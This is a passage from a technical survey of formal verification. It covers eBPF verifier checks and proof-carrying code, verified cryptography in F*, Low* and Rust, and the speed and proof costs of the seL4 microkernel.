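PREVAIL, an eBPF checker that runs outside the kernel, can track how the values in different registers relate to each other, so it accepts some safe programs that Linux rejects. Cai and colleagues argue that putting such an analysis inside the kernel would make the verifier slower and more complex, and that running it outside means trusting another program.

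*Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Gerhorst and Hönig, 2025) proposes using PREVAIL or the Rust compiler as an additional check before the Linux verifier. Because every program would have to pass both checks, a bug in either one would be less dangerous, but the proposal would not help developers whose safe programs the Linux verifier rejects.

Another tool, Agni, tests the verifier's rules for tracking numbers. It translates the kernel's C code for each rule into logical formulas, then uses an SMT solver to look for a real result outside the predicted range. For example, adding 10 to a number between 2 and 6 must give a range that includes 12–16. If a rule gave 12–15, the solver would find that 6 + 10 = 16 is missing. Kernel developers now run Agni as part of their automatic tests, and it has verified the rules for arithmetic and conditional jumps up to Linux 7.1-rc1.

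Agni's proofs cover an important part of the verifier but leave out much of the rest. Chen and colleagues examined a sample of 114 verifier faults, of which 30 involved reasoning about numbers. Others involved pointer types, pruning or the behaviour of kernel functions. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues found that some rules were unsound on their own and became sound only after a later step that all the rules share. A developer who changed that step could therefore break these rules without editing them.

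Agni also missed the problem with impossible branches. Its theorem requires every value that can occur to remain in the verifier's description. No values can occur on an impossible branch, so the theorem holds there whatever the verifier does.

### Proofs supplied with the program

With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the kernel only checks the proof. This lets the kernel accept programs whose safety is hard to prove, because checking a proof can be quick and simple even when finding it takes a powerful solver.

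Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), published in 2025, uses this method only where the ordinary verifier fails. For the 800-byte buffer, it works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier cannot show that the second record ends by byte 800. It writes down the condition for a failure, which is that 0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800.
2. The kernel pauses and sends this condition to a solver outside the kernel.
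3. The solver finds that no value of n satisfies the condition and returns a proof. Its main steps simplify n + (800 − n) to 800 and show that 800 > 800 is false.
4. The kernel checks every step. If the proof is correct, the verifier accepts the write and continues.

The full proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, since a wrong proof should fail the check.

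*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposes adding BCF to Linux and reports that BCF could verify 403 of 512 programs that the kernel had refused. Starovoitov (2025) replied that many of the failures looked alike and asked which specific gaps in the verifier caused them. If a few patterns explain most refusals, improving the verifier's own rules might be simpler than adding a proof checker. Sun answered that there were further patterns and that some came from poor tracking of relationships between registers.

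BCF's proof checker also adds about 5,000 lines of C to the trusted computing base. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise the checker, they found 13 bugs. It skipped some proof steps. One multiplication rule was true for ordinary whole numbers but false for fixed-size numbers, where a product can wrap around. In 8-bit signed arithmetic, 64 × 2 gives −128. Cai and colleagues built false proofs that the kernel accepted, which could have allowed unsafe programs to run.

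Their replacement, Keel, is itself verified. They described the checker as a program in the proof assistant Lean and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. They then proved that a C version refines this description, handles memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. AI tools helped write the code and proofs, and Lean checked every proof. The part connecting the C code to the description is 52,398 lines long.

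The verified checker, Keel, removes the known ways to forge a proof. It was also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, mainly because it stores each expression only once. In tests on 1,588 files of eBPF programs from real projects, kernels with either checker loaded the same 1,226 files and refused the other 362.

Keel's guarantee also depends on the original verifier. If the verifier records the wrong condition, or wrongly treats an operation as needing no proof, Keel cannot correct the mistake. Earlier designs were intended to prove more about each program. ExoBPF supplied complete proofs, but these became very large and the project ended.

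### Replacing the verifier with Rust or run-time checks

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue that relying solely on bytecode checks is "untenable". They say developers must work hard to satisfy the verifier but do not get the promised safety, because an accepted program can break the verifier's guarantees by calling kernel functions. The figures from Chen and colleagues support the point about safety, since two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were in the code that runs or serves eBPF programs.

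*Rex* (2025) proposes, as an alternative, writing kernel extensions in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces memory safety. A small runtime system handles what the compiler does not check, including termination and stack use. Programmers no longer have to prove to a verifier that every loop is short or keep the compiler from rearranging a check. But the kernel no longer checks the compiled program, so it has to trust the Rust compiler, the runtime and whoever built the program. Rex also cannot remove bugs from the existing C code that its extensions call.

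Run-time checks can also be added to eBPF without replacing the verifier. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) presents a way to keep programs within the verifier's approximations while they run, so that a mistaken approximation does less harm. The prototype reduced the amount of trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slowed programs by 1.2% on average. Because this slowdown is small, avoiding all run-time checks is a weak reason to trust the whole verifier.

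## Writing verified cryptography in a subset of F*

A cryptographic standard defines the correct output for every input, which gives proofs about cryptographic code an exact specification. The Linux verifier has no such specification for eBPF programs. Cryptographic code can also be short. TweetNaCl, the C library that SPARKNaCl reimplements, has 700 lines.

In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues counted 11 vulnerabilities reported between 2016 and 2017 in the core cryptographic algorithms of OpenSSL, a widely used library. Six were memory errors, three timing leaks and two arithmetic errors. Even an obscure arithmetic error can let an attacker recover a private key, and random tests will almost never find one that affects a single input in 2⁶⁴. Such errors still occur. In November 2026 RustSec, a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, listed an arithmetic bug in an optimised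 version of the elliptic-curve library curve25519-dalek.

### F* and Low*

In 2016 researchers at Microsoft, the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University began Project Everest to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. They wrote most of the code in F*, a programming language whose types can include logical statements. For example, a type can contain only the whole numbers from 0 to 9. F* generates verification conditions from the types and sends them to the SMT solver Z3, and programmers can add lemmas when Z3 can't prove a condition without them.

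Full F* normally needs a garbage collector, which is slow and makes timing hard to control. The team therefore wrote the code meant for release in Low*, a subset of F* that corresponds closely to C:

- **Numbers** are machine integers of fixed size, such as 32 or 64 bits.
- **Memory** consists of arrays and records that the program places explicitly on the stack or the heap.
- **Functions** are first-order, so the program cannot create functions or pass them around while it runs.
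- **Pointers** do not allow general pointer arithmetic or conversion to integers.

The KaRaMeL compiler (called KReMLin until 2022) removes the proofs and translates the rest into C. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) reports that readable output was important for adoption, because users could review the C code and maintain it even if the F* team disappeared.

The restriction on functions applies only to the final program. Programmers can write a general routine that takes other functions as parameters, verify it once, and have F* produce a specialised first-order version for each use. One such routine covers an encryption standard that allows 24 combinations of algorithms.

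Low* is much less suitable for linked data structures. A library for doubly linked lists took one team member more than six months, because the proofs had to show which parts of memory each operation left unchanged. The original HACL*, the project's main cryptographic library, avoided most of this work by using a few arrays and never allocating memory on the heap.

### One addition, from specification to C

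Poly1305 is an algorithm that computes a short tag for a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. It works with whole numbers modulo the prime 2¹³⁰ − 5. Zinzindohoué and colleagues specify its addition in F* almost as a textbook would:

```
let prime = pow2 130 - 5
type felem = e:int{0 <= e /\ e < prime}
let fadd (e1:felem) (e2:felem) : felem = (e1 + e2) % prime
```

The processor cannot add 130-bit numbers in one step, so the fast version splits each number into three parts, called limbs, of 44, 44 and 42 bits. An array b represents the number

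value(b) = b₀ + 2⁴⁴·b₁ + 2⁸⁸·b₂.

Each limb occupies a 64-bit word with at least 20 spare bits, so the program can add limbs separately and postpone the carries. In decimal, adding 57 and 68 this way gives 11 tens and 15 units, which still represent 11·10 + 15 = 125 although neither 11 nor 15 is a single digit.

In Low*, the function fsum takes two such arrays, a and b, and adds each limb of b to the matching limb of a without carrying.

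Its contract links this code to the specification:

- **Precondition:** both arrays exist in memory, they do not overlap, and each of the three sums fits in 64 bits.
- **Postcondition:** only a changes, and its new value modulo the prime is the fadd of the two old values.

The proof rests on a short calculation:

(a₀ + b₀) + 2⁴⁴(a₁ + b₁) + 2⁸⁸(a₂ + b₂) = value(a) + value(b).

Taking remainders modulo the prime gives the postcondition. If a sum overflowed, the processor would drop 2⁶⁴ from it and the equation would no longer hold. The programmer has to give F* two lemmas, one about how limbs represent numbers and one about remainders of sums.

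After KaRaMeL removes the contract, the C code is essentially this:

```c
void fsum(uint64_t *a, uint64_t *b)
{
    a[0] = a[0] + b[0];
    a[1] = a[1] + b[1];
    a[2] = a[2] + b[2];
}
```

Nothing in the C code prevents overflow, so every verified caller must prove that it has carried early enough. Programmers often get this wrong. Zinzindohoué and colleagues list four recent carry bugs in OpenSSL and one in TweetNaCl. Other bugs have been found in code for Curve25519, an elliptic curve that two parties use to agree on a secret key. In 2014 Adam Langley reported that his C implementation, a leading one, sometimes skipped a necessary reduction modulo the prime. Code with this bug would fail the HACL* proof, because the specification requires the final number to be smaller than the prime.

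The proof also showed that Langley's code carried more often than necessary. Removing the extra carries saved about 3,400 processor cycles per key agreement and made the verified version about 2.2% faster than the original.

### Keeping secrets out of branches and addresses

The kernel defences described earlier do not stop a program from leaking a key through its own running time. HACL* uses a rule called secret independence, under which secrets must not affect which branch a program takes or which memory addresses it accesses.

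Low* enforces the rule with two kinds of integer. Programs use public integers for lengths, counters and array positions, and secret integers for keys and everything computed from them. The secret type is abstract, so code can handle its values only through a fixed list of operations. The list includes addition and bitwise operations but excludes ordinary comparisons, conversion to a public integer, and division, whose running time can depend on the numbers. The type checker therefore rejects a test such as "if key = 0" or the use of a key byte as an array position.

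Programs can still make choices that depend on secrets. The function eq_mask compares two secret integers and returns a word of all ones if they are equal and all zeros otherwise. A program can then select a or b without branching:

```
mask   = eq_mask(x, y)
result = (a & mask) | (b & ~mask)
```

If x and y are equal, the first half gives a and the second gives zero. If they differ, the result is b. The processor executes the same instructions either way.

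*Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F∗* (2017) proves the theorem behind this method. Like noninterference in seL4, the theorem compares two runs of a program. If the runs differ only in their secret integers, an attacker who sees every branch and memory address cannot tell them apart. The theorem does not cover power consumption or processors on which multiplication takes variable time. The type system rejects some fast code, including versions of the AES cipher that use secret bytes as table indices.

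The proofs do not show that the algorithms are hard to break, and they depend on the F* type checker, Z3, KaRaMeL and, usually, an ordinary C compiler. Researchers proved the translation to C correct on paper, but only for a simplified model. The compiler could also undo secret independence. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns that compilers sometimes turn carefully written code back into code that branches on secrets.

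### The cost and speed of HACL*

The 2017 version of HACL* had 801 lines of specification and 22,926 lines of Low* code and proofs, which produced 7,225 lines of C. That is about 3 lines of source per line of C, far below seL4's ratio. Cryptographic routines have no kernel-wide invariants to preserve, and Z3 automated much of the proof.

The table shows some of the results from Zinzindohoué and colleagues, measured on a 64-bit Intel machine. The figures are processor cycles per byte, or per key agreement for Curve25519, so lower is faster.

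| Algorithm | Low* code and proofs | C code | HACL* speed | OpenSSL in C | OpenSSL in assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (hash function) | 622 lines | 313 lines | 13.43 | 16.11 | 7.77 |
| ChaCha20 (cipher) | 691 lines | 243 lines | 6.37 | 7.84 | 1.24 |
| ChaCha20 with vector instructions | 1,656 lines | 355 lines | 2.87 | Not given | 1.24 |
| Poly1305 | 3,208 lines | 451 lines | 2.19 | 2.16 | 0.67 |
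| Curve25519 | 1,901 lines, plus shared libraries | 798 lines | 154,580 | 358,764 | Not given |

Simple ciphers and hash functions took around one person-week each. Poly1305 and the elliptic-curve algorithms took several person-months because their arithmetic is more complex.

The verified C code was therefore about as fast as OpenSSL's C code, and sometimes much faster, but it was much slower than OpenSSL's assembly code. Signing with the Ed25519 algorithm took about 2.6 times as long as in Libsodium, another unverified library, because HACL* did not use precomputed tables. On 32-bit machines, algorithms that depend on large-number arithmetic ran about three times slower than they could have.

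### Verified assembly

C was especially slow for AES-GCM, an encryption method that protects over 91% of secure web traffic. Intel processors have special instructions for AES, but portable C cannot use them. Project Everest built Vale, a tool for proving assembly code correct. Vale describes the program in F*, which checks the description against a model of the processor. A mistake in Vale causes the proof to fail, so users need to trust only the processor model, F* and a simple program that prints the instructions.

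The first verified assembly version of AES-GCM was 3,670 times as fast as the verified C version, but OpenSSL was still 6.5 times faster. To close the gap, the team translated OpenSSL's code into Vale and proved it correct. This was hard because the code mixes encryption, authentication and memory access to keep the processor busy. One researcher spent two days convinced the code was wrong in a rare case, then found an invariant showing that it was correct.

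The team later found an easier method. They verified a clearly organised version of the code, which needed a third as many lines of proof, then rearranged its instructions with verified transformations. An automatic search for the best arrangement on each processor produced code up to 27% faster than OpenSSL's.

*EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) combined the C and assembly code in one library, which detects what the processor supports and chooses the fastest suitable version. More than 124,000 lines of verified source produced about 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly. For Curve25519, the library's combination of C and assembly was faster than any other known implementation, verified or not. But Brzuska and colleagues say that no outside user had asked for the automatic selection, since most already had their own.

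### Use in Firefox, Linux and Python

Project Everest did not finish verifying the handshake that starts a secure web connection. Other projects took individual algorithms from it, often by copying a few C files.

| Software | Code in use | When | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | About 17 algorithms from HACL*, in C | Integration began in 2017 | Memory safety, correctness and secret independence of the F* source |
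| Firefox | Curve25519 from Vale | By 2025 | The same properties for the assembly code |
| Linux kernel | EverCrypt's Curve25519, in the WireGuard network software | WireGuard joined the kernel in 2020 | The same properties for the F* source or assembly code |
| Python | Hash functions and HMAC, which authenticates messages using a hash | Hash functions from 2023, HMAC in version 3.14 (October 2025) | The same properties for the F* source |
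| Firefox | Post-quantum code from libcrux | By 2025 | Run-time safety and correctness of selected Rust modules |

Python's developers adopted the code after a serious bug was found in Python's SHA-3 hash function in 2022. In April 2025 Protzenko, a HACL* developer, announced that Python had 15,000 lines of verified cryptography. Before Python could use the code, the HACL* developers had to change it and its proofs, because the original proofs did not fully account for failed memory allocations. They also replace some preconditions with run-time checks, because unverified C programs might violate those preconditions.

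### Verifying Rust code with hax

Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen, a company where Bhargavan leads research, writes them directly in Rust for its library libcrux. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, where programmers prove that it cannot crash and that it matches its specification. This lets ordinary Rust developers maintain the code, but the translation into F* becomes part of the trusted computing base.

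The main algorithms are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. In July 2025, the documentation for Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) described the portable and Intel AVX2 versions as formally verified, but not the Arm version, which the package also contains.

### Bugs around the proofs

Bhargavan reports that HACL* developers found two errors in its specifications in nine years of use. Bugs were more common in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that support the generated code, for example in handling byte order on unusual machines. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in distributed systems, where small connecting layers caused most of the failures.

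The record of libcrux is more disputed. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app because different versions of the code used different byte orders. Another let a 32-bit message counter return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program reused an encryption value that must be unique.

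The other four were in specifications or proofs. One was in a step of ML-KEM that expands a d-bit number y by computing 3329·y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round the result of a division by N, a program can add N/2 to the numerator before dividing, then discard the fraction. For d = 1, N is 2, so it should add 1. The specification added 1,664, which is correct only for the opposite step, where N is 3,329. For y = 0 it therefore gave 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

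The Rust code correctly returned 0, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. Nobody noticed because the build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proof. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, describes two similar cases. The specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a conversion that the Rust code performed, and a lemma stated that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the modules involved as verified.

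Bhargavan wrote on 12 February 2026 that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that every change had to pass verification again. Symbolic Software replied that the project's automatic tests never switched on checking for the slowest modules. None of its three examples shows a wrong result from code with a checked proof, so Bhargavan's first statement may be true in a narrow sense. But a module whose proof nobody has checked is not verified, and users who relied on the documentation would have thought it was.

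Cryspen said it was revising its documentation to make it more precise, and stressed that libcrux was still a pre-release library. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great" with the security advisories. Cryspen had published its own advisories by 25 March.

### Gaps between Rust and its model

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax itself. It uses small programs written to expose differences between Rust code and its F* model:

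- **Assumptions:** a programmer can tell F* to assume a statement without proof, as with SPARK's "pragma Assume". One program set a bit that it should have cleared, then assumed that the bit was clear. Because of this contradiction, F* accepted every later claim in the function.
- **While loops:** if the programmer does not supply a quantity that decreases on each pass, hax supplies the constant 0. F* then requires 0 < 0, so it cannot prove anything useful about the loop. ML-DSA uses such a loop to discard signatures that could reveal the key.
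- **Overflow:** the model assumes that an overflow stops the program, but in a normal release build the number wraps around.
- **Rotations:** F* knows that rotating the bits of a word gives another word, but not which one. Symbolic Software says that a version of ChaCha20 with the wrong rotation amounts would therefore pass.

The first two are serious, though an assessor can search for assumptions and Symbolic Software describes the loop problem as a one-line fix. Overflow matters only if a caller breaks a precondition, which verified callers cannot do. The claim about rotations holds for a proof that the program never crashes, but code that rotated by 15 would fail a contract requiring a rotation by 16, because F* could not prove the results equal. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax works properly for simple arithmetic and loops with fixed limits.

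Microsoft verifies SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, differently. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for the Rust versions of ML-KEM and SHA-3 in test releases of Windows. The tool Aeneas translates the code into Lean, starting from a later stage of Rust compilation than hax does. AI agents write many of the proofs, and Lean checks them.

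Unlike Low*, Aeneas does not require developers to write in a special language or add annotations for the proof. The method still depends on restrictions, because Aeneas supports only a subset of Rust and uses Rust's ownership rules to avoid most reasoning about aliasing. Microsoft reports proofs of functional correctness and relies on Rust for memory safety, but it does not report a proof of secret independence. People must also write and review the Lean models of some special processor instructions by hand. In similar code in libcrux, an unverified substitute for an Arm instruction produced wrong SHA-3 results in 2025.

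## Measuring what verification cost seL4 in speed

One of the first attempts to verify an operating system, UCLA Secure Unix in the late 1970s, made the kernel about ten times slower. Klein and colleagues explain that even pointers were a serious problem for the proof tools of the time, so the developers had to simplify the code. The seL4 team aimed to stay within 10% of the fastest comparable kernels, according to *Performance*, the project's page of benchmark results.

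Developers of microkernels usually measure speed by timing a short message from one program to another. On Linux, a program that writes to a disk makes one call to the kernel. On a microkernel, the same write can take four messages, because the program sends one to the file system, the file system sends one to the disk driver, and both reply.

Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* describes the standard test, which sends the shortest possible message between two programs with separate address spaces (each program's own view of memory). The test runs in a tight loop, so all the code and data are already in the cache. Trustworthy Systems concedes that people can debate how meaningful this is. The test leaves out long messages, messages between processor cores, and the work of drivers and file systems. It also doesn't measure how much a message slows the programs afterwards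 by pushing their data out of the cache.

### The fast path and its proof

In 2009 Klein and colleagues compared seL4 with OKL4, a related commercial microkernel, on the same Arm board:

| Kernel and code | Processor cycles for one message |
|---|---|
| OKL4, hand-written assembly | 206 |
| seL4, optimised C | 224 |
| OKL4, ordinary C | 756 |

The optimised seL4 code was 9% slower than OKL4's assembly, but nobody had verified it yet. This code is the fast path, which handles the most common messages in four steps:

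1. A program calls the kernel, and the kernel goes straight to the fast path.
2. The fast path checks that the message fits in the processor's registers, that it transfers no capabilities, and that a receiver with high enough priority is waiting.
3. If any check fails, the ordinary code starts the call again from the beginning.
4. If every check succeeds, the kernel delivers the message and switches directly to the receiver.

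The team later proved that the fast path behaves exactly like the ordinary code. The main difficulty was that the fast path works in a different order. When a server replies to one client and waits for the next, the ordinary code finishes the reply before it looks up the capability for the wait. The fast path does both sets of checks first. The team therefore identified the part of the kernel's state that the lookup depends on, and proved that replying never changes it. Verifying the fast path, whose two main functions total 287 lines of C, took one experienced engineer about five months and 5,913 lines of proof.

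The proof work uncovered a few bugs in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the time from 224 to 259 cycles. In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported that further optimisation had reduced it to 227 cycles, about 10% more than OKL4. Their best unverified version took 188 cycles. They saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the remaining optimisations, but the gains were small and each change required more proof work.

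The increase to 259 cycles was needed for correct behaviour, since the faster version had bugs. The gap between 188 and 227 cycles is a better estimate of how much the proof slowed seL4. Both differences are small compared with the slowdown from missing the fast path. On the same board, a call took 220 cycles on the fast path and 1,522 on the ordinary one.

Other microkernels in the L4 family, which includes seL4 and OKL4, typically have fast paths written in assembly. The seL4 team used C so that their existing proof tools would work. Blackham and Heiser (2012) describe in *Correct, Fast, Maintainable* how they tuned the C code by examining the instructions the compiler produced. In one place, the code read a value from memory and tested it, then did the same with another value. The processor had to wait two cycles after each read. Moving the second read before the first test cut the total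 wait from four cycles to one.

Blackham and Heiser got no further benefit from tuning an assembly version by hand. They limit this conclusion to simple processors that have many registers and start one instruction at a time, and acknowledge that tuning the C code made it harder to follow.

### Current figures

The table shows how many cycles seL4 takes to call a program in another address space, according to the project's October 2024 and November 2026 results. The last column matters because the benchmarks use the fast path even where nobody has verified it.

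| Processor | 2024 | 2026 | Fast path verified on this architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm Cortex-A9 | 317 | 372 | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm Cortex-A57 | 407 | 419 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V U54 | 491 | 744 | No |
| Intel Haswell | 579 | 790 | No |
| Intel Skylake, without Meltdown protection | 381 | 741 | No |

The Skylake figure almost doubled on the same type of processor. A likely reason is a change in how seL4 handles the registers for floating-point arithmetic. seL4's *FPU Context Switching* explains that the kernel now saves and restores them as needed for every program allowed to use them. In its release notes, the seL4 Foundation tells developers who want to keep the old speed to switch off floating-point access for programs that don't need it. The calling program in the 2026 benchmark has this access. The compiler also changed between the two sets of results, so the figures don't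 show how much each change contributed.

Comparing results from different processors is even less reliable. L4Re's *Performance Overview* reports that the same unverified microkernel, a relative of seL4, takes 384 cycles to send a message between address spaces on an Arm Cortex-A76, 691 on a Cortex-A53 and 702 on a Cortex-A72. An older L4 kernel, Hazelnut, took 273 cycles on a Pentium II and 1,008 on a Pentium 4, although the time in nanoseconds was about the same because the Pentium 4 had a faster clock.

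Security settings also affect message speed. Meltdown is an attack that lets a program read the kernel's memory on some processors. The usual defence gives the kernel its own address space, which adds another address-space switch to each message. Some benchmarks also measure one message while others measure a message and its reply, and the 2009 figures include only time spent inside the kernel.

The most comparable published figures for seL4 and L4Re are for the Cortex-A53. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) reports 249 cycles for a seL4 call and 268 for a reply on a Raspberry Pi with this processor. L4Re's figure of 691 cycles is about 2.7 times as high, but it comes from a different board and benchmark.

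### Tests of several kernels on one machine

The seL4 project says its kernel is 2 to 10 times as fast as any other microkernel on important benchmarks, but it publishes measurements only of seL4. Heiser explained on the project's mailing list that people might not believe the team's figures for competing kernels, and that the team might not tune those kernels well. Leo, the user who had raised the question, replied that publishing the figures would still be better than making the claim without evidence, since competitors could respond with their own results.

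Mi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *SkyBridge*, provide an independent comparison. They tested three microkernels on the same Intel Skylake machine. A message and its reply took:

- 986 cycles on seL4
- 2,717 cycles on Fiasco.OC, the kernel used in L4Re
- 8,157 cycles on Zircon, from Google

Mi and colleagues attribute the differences to design. Fiasco.OC may handle postponed requests during a message. Zircon has no fast path, may run its scheduler, and copies each message twice. Mi and colleagues were presenting a way to speed up all three kernels, so they had little reason to favour seL4. *seL4 State of the Union* (Heiser, 2020) lists another outside study, which measured 1,450 cycles for seL4, 3,057 for Fiasco.OC and 8,151 for Zircon. Its seL4 figure is almost 50% higher than Mi and colleagues' figure, but the kernels rank in the same order.

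Mi and colleagues also broke down the time for one seL4 message:

| Part | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Entering and leaving the kernel | 209 |
| Switching address spaces | 186 |
| Security checks and other kernel code | 98 |
| Total | 493 |

The first two parts are the time taken by the processor's own operations. Even if all the kernel's checks and other code took no time, a message would be only 20% faster, so any slowdown from designing this path for verification must be smaller than that. However, this test used an Intel processor, for which the fast path has no proof. The best evidence about verified code is still the older Arm result of 227 cycles.

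A test described in the mailing-list thread *seL4 vs QNX and Linux benchmarks* gave the opposite result. It timed 10,000 exchanges on each system inside the virtual-machine program VirtualBox. An exchange took 11.4 to 13.6 microseconds on seL4 and 0.6 to 6.3 on QNX with a custom server that copied each message. On Linux, writing to a device that discards its input took 0.4 to 0.5 microseconds.

The seL4 result probably does not reflect the speed of its message code. At 3 GHz, 11.4 microseconds is about 34,000 cycles, or 35 times what Mi and colleagues measured without a virtual machine. The Linux test did not involve a second program. Something in the setup evidently slowed seL4 down, but the test does not identify it. Anyone planning to run seL4 inside a virtual machine should measure that arrangement directly.

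### The cost of separating programs

Mi and colleagues built a small data store on seL4 from a client, an encryption server and a storage server. They compared three arrangements on a single core and one on several cores. In the second arrangement below, the programs shared an address space but waited as long as passing messages would have taken. The figures are average cycles per operation.

| Arrangement | 16-byte keys and values | 1,024-byte keys and values |
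|---|---|---|
| One address space, ordinary function calls | 2,707 | 14,652 |
| The same, with added delays | 4,735 | 16,906 |
| Separate address spaces, seL4 messages | 7,929 | 20,577 |
| Separate address spaces on different cores | 18,895 | 32,061 |

For small records, separation almost tripled the time on a single core. The messages took about 2,000 of the extra cycles. The other 3,200 came from disruption to the caches and stored address translations, which the standard message test does not measure. For larger records, where the programs did more work between messages, separation added 40% to the time.

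An unverified microkernel that separates programs in the same way would also have these overheads. SkyBridge avoids some of them with a processor feature that lets one program switch directly into another's address space. It cut the time for a message and its reply to 396 cycles, but it bypasses the kernel during communication and adds a layer of 1,500 lines of code beneath the kernel.

Xu and colleagues removed the hardware separation entirely. Their kernel, safeL4, relies on Rust's type system to keep components apart, so a message becomes a function call. A call took 32 cycles and a reply 12, compared with 249 and 268 on seL4. These figures also undermine a statement on seL4's performance page that its messages take about as long as normal function calls. But safeL4's approach adds the Rust compiler and libraries to the trusted computing base.

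### Comparisons with Linux

Xu and colleagues ran the database SQLite on a Raspberry Pi and found that seL4 was faster than Linux. But on seL4, the database, file system and drivers all shared one address space, so they exchanged no messages. The result is therefore weak evidence of how seL4 would perform in a system divided into isolated components.

LionsOS is a better test because it is highly modular. It is an operating system for embedded devices, built on seL4 and its driver framework. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues report in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) that it outperforms Linux.

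A contributor to the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* objects that the driver framework's network test mainly compares two network stacks, the software that implements internet protocols. The seL4 system uses lwIP, a simple, single-threaded stack, while Linux's stack has many more features and can serve many connections on many cores. The test also measured only full-sized packets, although many embedded systems mostly send small ones. The contributor expects small packets to favour seL4 even more.

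The same person had written voice-communication software that ran on both systems, and roughly estimated that seL4 could handle about four times the load. The seL4 version used a network stack written specially for the job. The estimate is still useful evidence that a carefully designed system can more than make up for the time spent passing messages. It does not show that replacing Linux with seL4 would speed up existing software, and the contributor warned that seL4 generally takes much more effort to get working.

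### Restrictions that helped speed and restrictions that reduced it

Some choices that simplified the proof also helped performance. Earlier L4 kernels already ran mostly without interruption because this made typical operations faster. Using a single kernel stack saves memory. The seL4 team also wrote a tool that generates both the code for packing several values into one word and the proofs about that code. On Arm, the generated code was smaller and faster than the compiler's own version.

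Writing the fast path in C made little difference to its speed on the simple Arm processor that Blackham and Heiser studied. The bans on function pointers and on pointers to local variables cannot have slowed it much there either, because the complete fast path came within about 10% of hand-written assembly.

Three choices did have a measurable or likely cost:

- **Simple algorithms:** the team at first left out a standard table of bits for finding the highest-priority thread quickly, to keep the code simple. They added it later, when they were trying to shorten the kernel's longest delays.
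- **Less compiler optimisation:** compiling at the moderate level that the 2014 machine-code proof needed made ordinary message calls 17% slower than at the usual level. It made fast-path calls 38% slower, although that proof did not cover the fast path itself.
- **Few points for handling interrupts:** the team accepted longer delays to keep the proof manageable.

Verification had by far its largest effect on interrupt delay. Klein and colleagues calculated in 2014 that seL4 might take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt, though the longest delay they observed was 95. They estimated that a version that didn't need to be verified could guarantee a response within about 60 microseconds, compared with 41 for QNX. Time protection also slows seL4, typically by a few per cent in the tests described earlier, but that slowdown comes from closing timing channels, not from the proof of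 functional correctness.

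## Budgeting for the proof, and for the features it delays

The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 proving it correct. Klein and colleagues break the effort down as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and tests | About 2 |
| C code | About 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and the formal model of C | About 9 |
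| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | Under 3 |

The two refinement proofs, which are specific to seL4, took 11 person-years. Invariants accounted for 80% of the effort on the larger proof. Writing the abstract specification took only about four person-months.

Developing the seL4 kernel itself took less work than the 4 person-years a standard cost model predicted, or the about 6 that Pistachio, an earlier L4 kernel, had taken. Writing it in Haskell first therefore probably saved money.

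The whole proof has about 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates the effort at half a person-day per line of C. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, so even a project with enough money may struggle to hire them.

Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years, because the tools and libraries now existed. Writing the kernel would take 2 more, for a total of 8, which is twice what the cost model predicted for an ordinary kernel of that size. Their estimate assumes a team that already knows the method. They compare this effort with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products. For seL4 that would be $87 million, and they argue that the certification would give far less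 assurance than the proof.

### The defects that the proof uncovered

Student projects and a port to x86 had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Verifying the C code took just under three person-years, or about one person-week for each of those 144 defects.

Most of these defects were simple mistakes, such as typos, code that someone had forgotten to update, and misreadings of the specification. For example, the Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one part of the kernel checked for zero. Many of the defects could still have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

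None of the 144 bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already found those while proving the design. That proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half of them fixed bugs, including missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier.

### What later changes cost

A verified kernel needs new proof work whenever its code changes. Klein and colleagues had no formula for the cost, but they recorded several examples:

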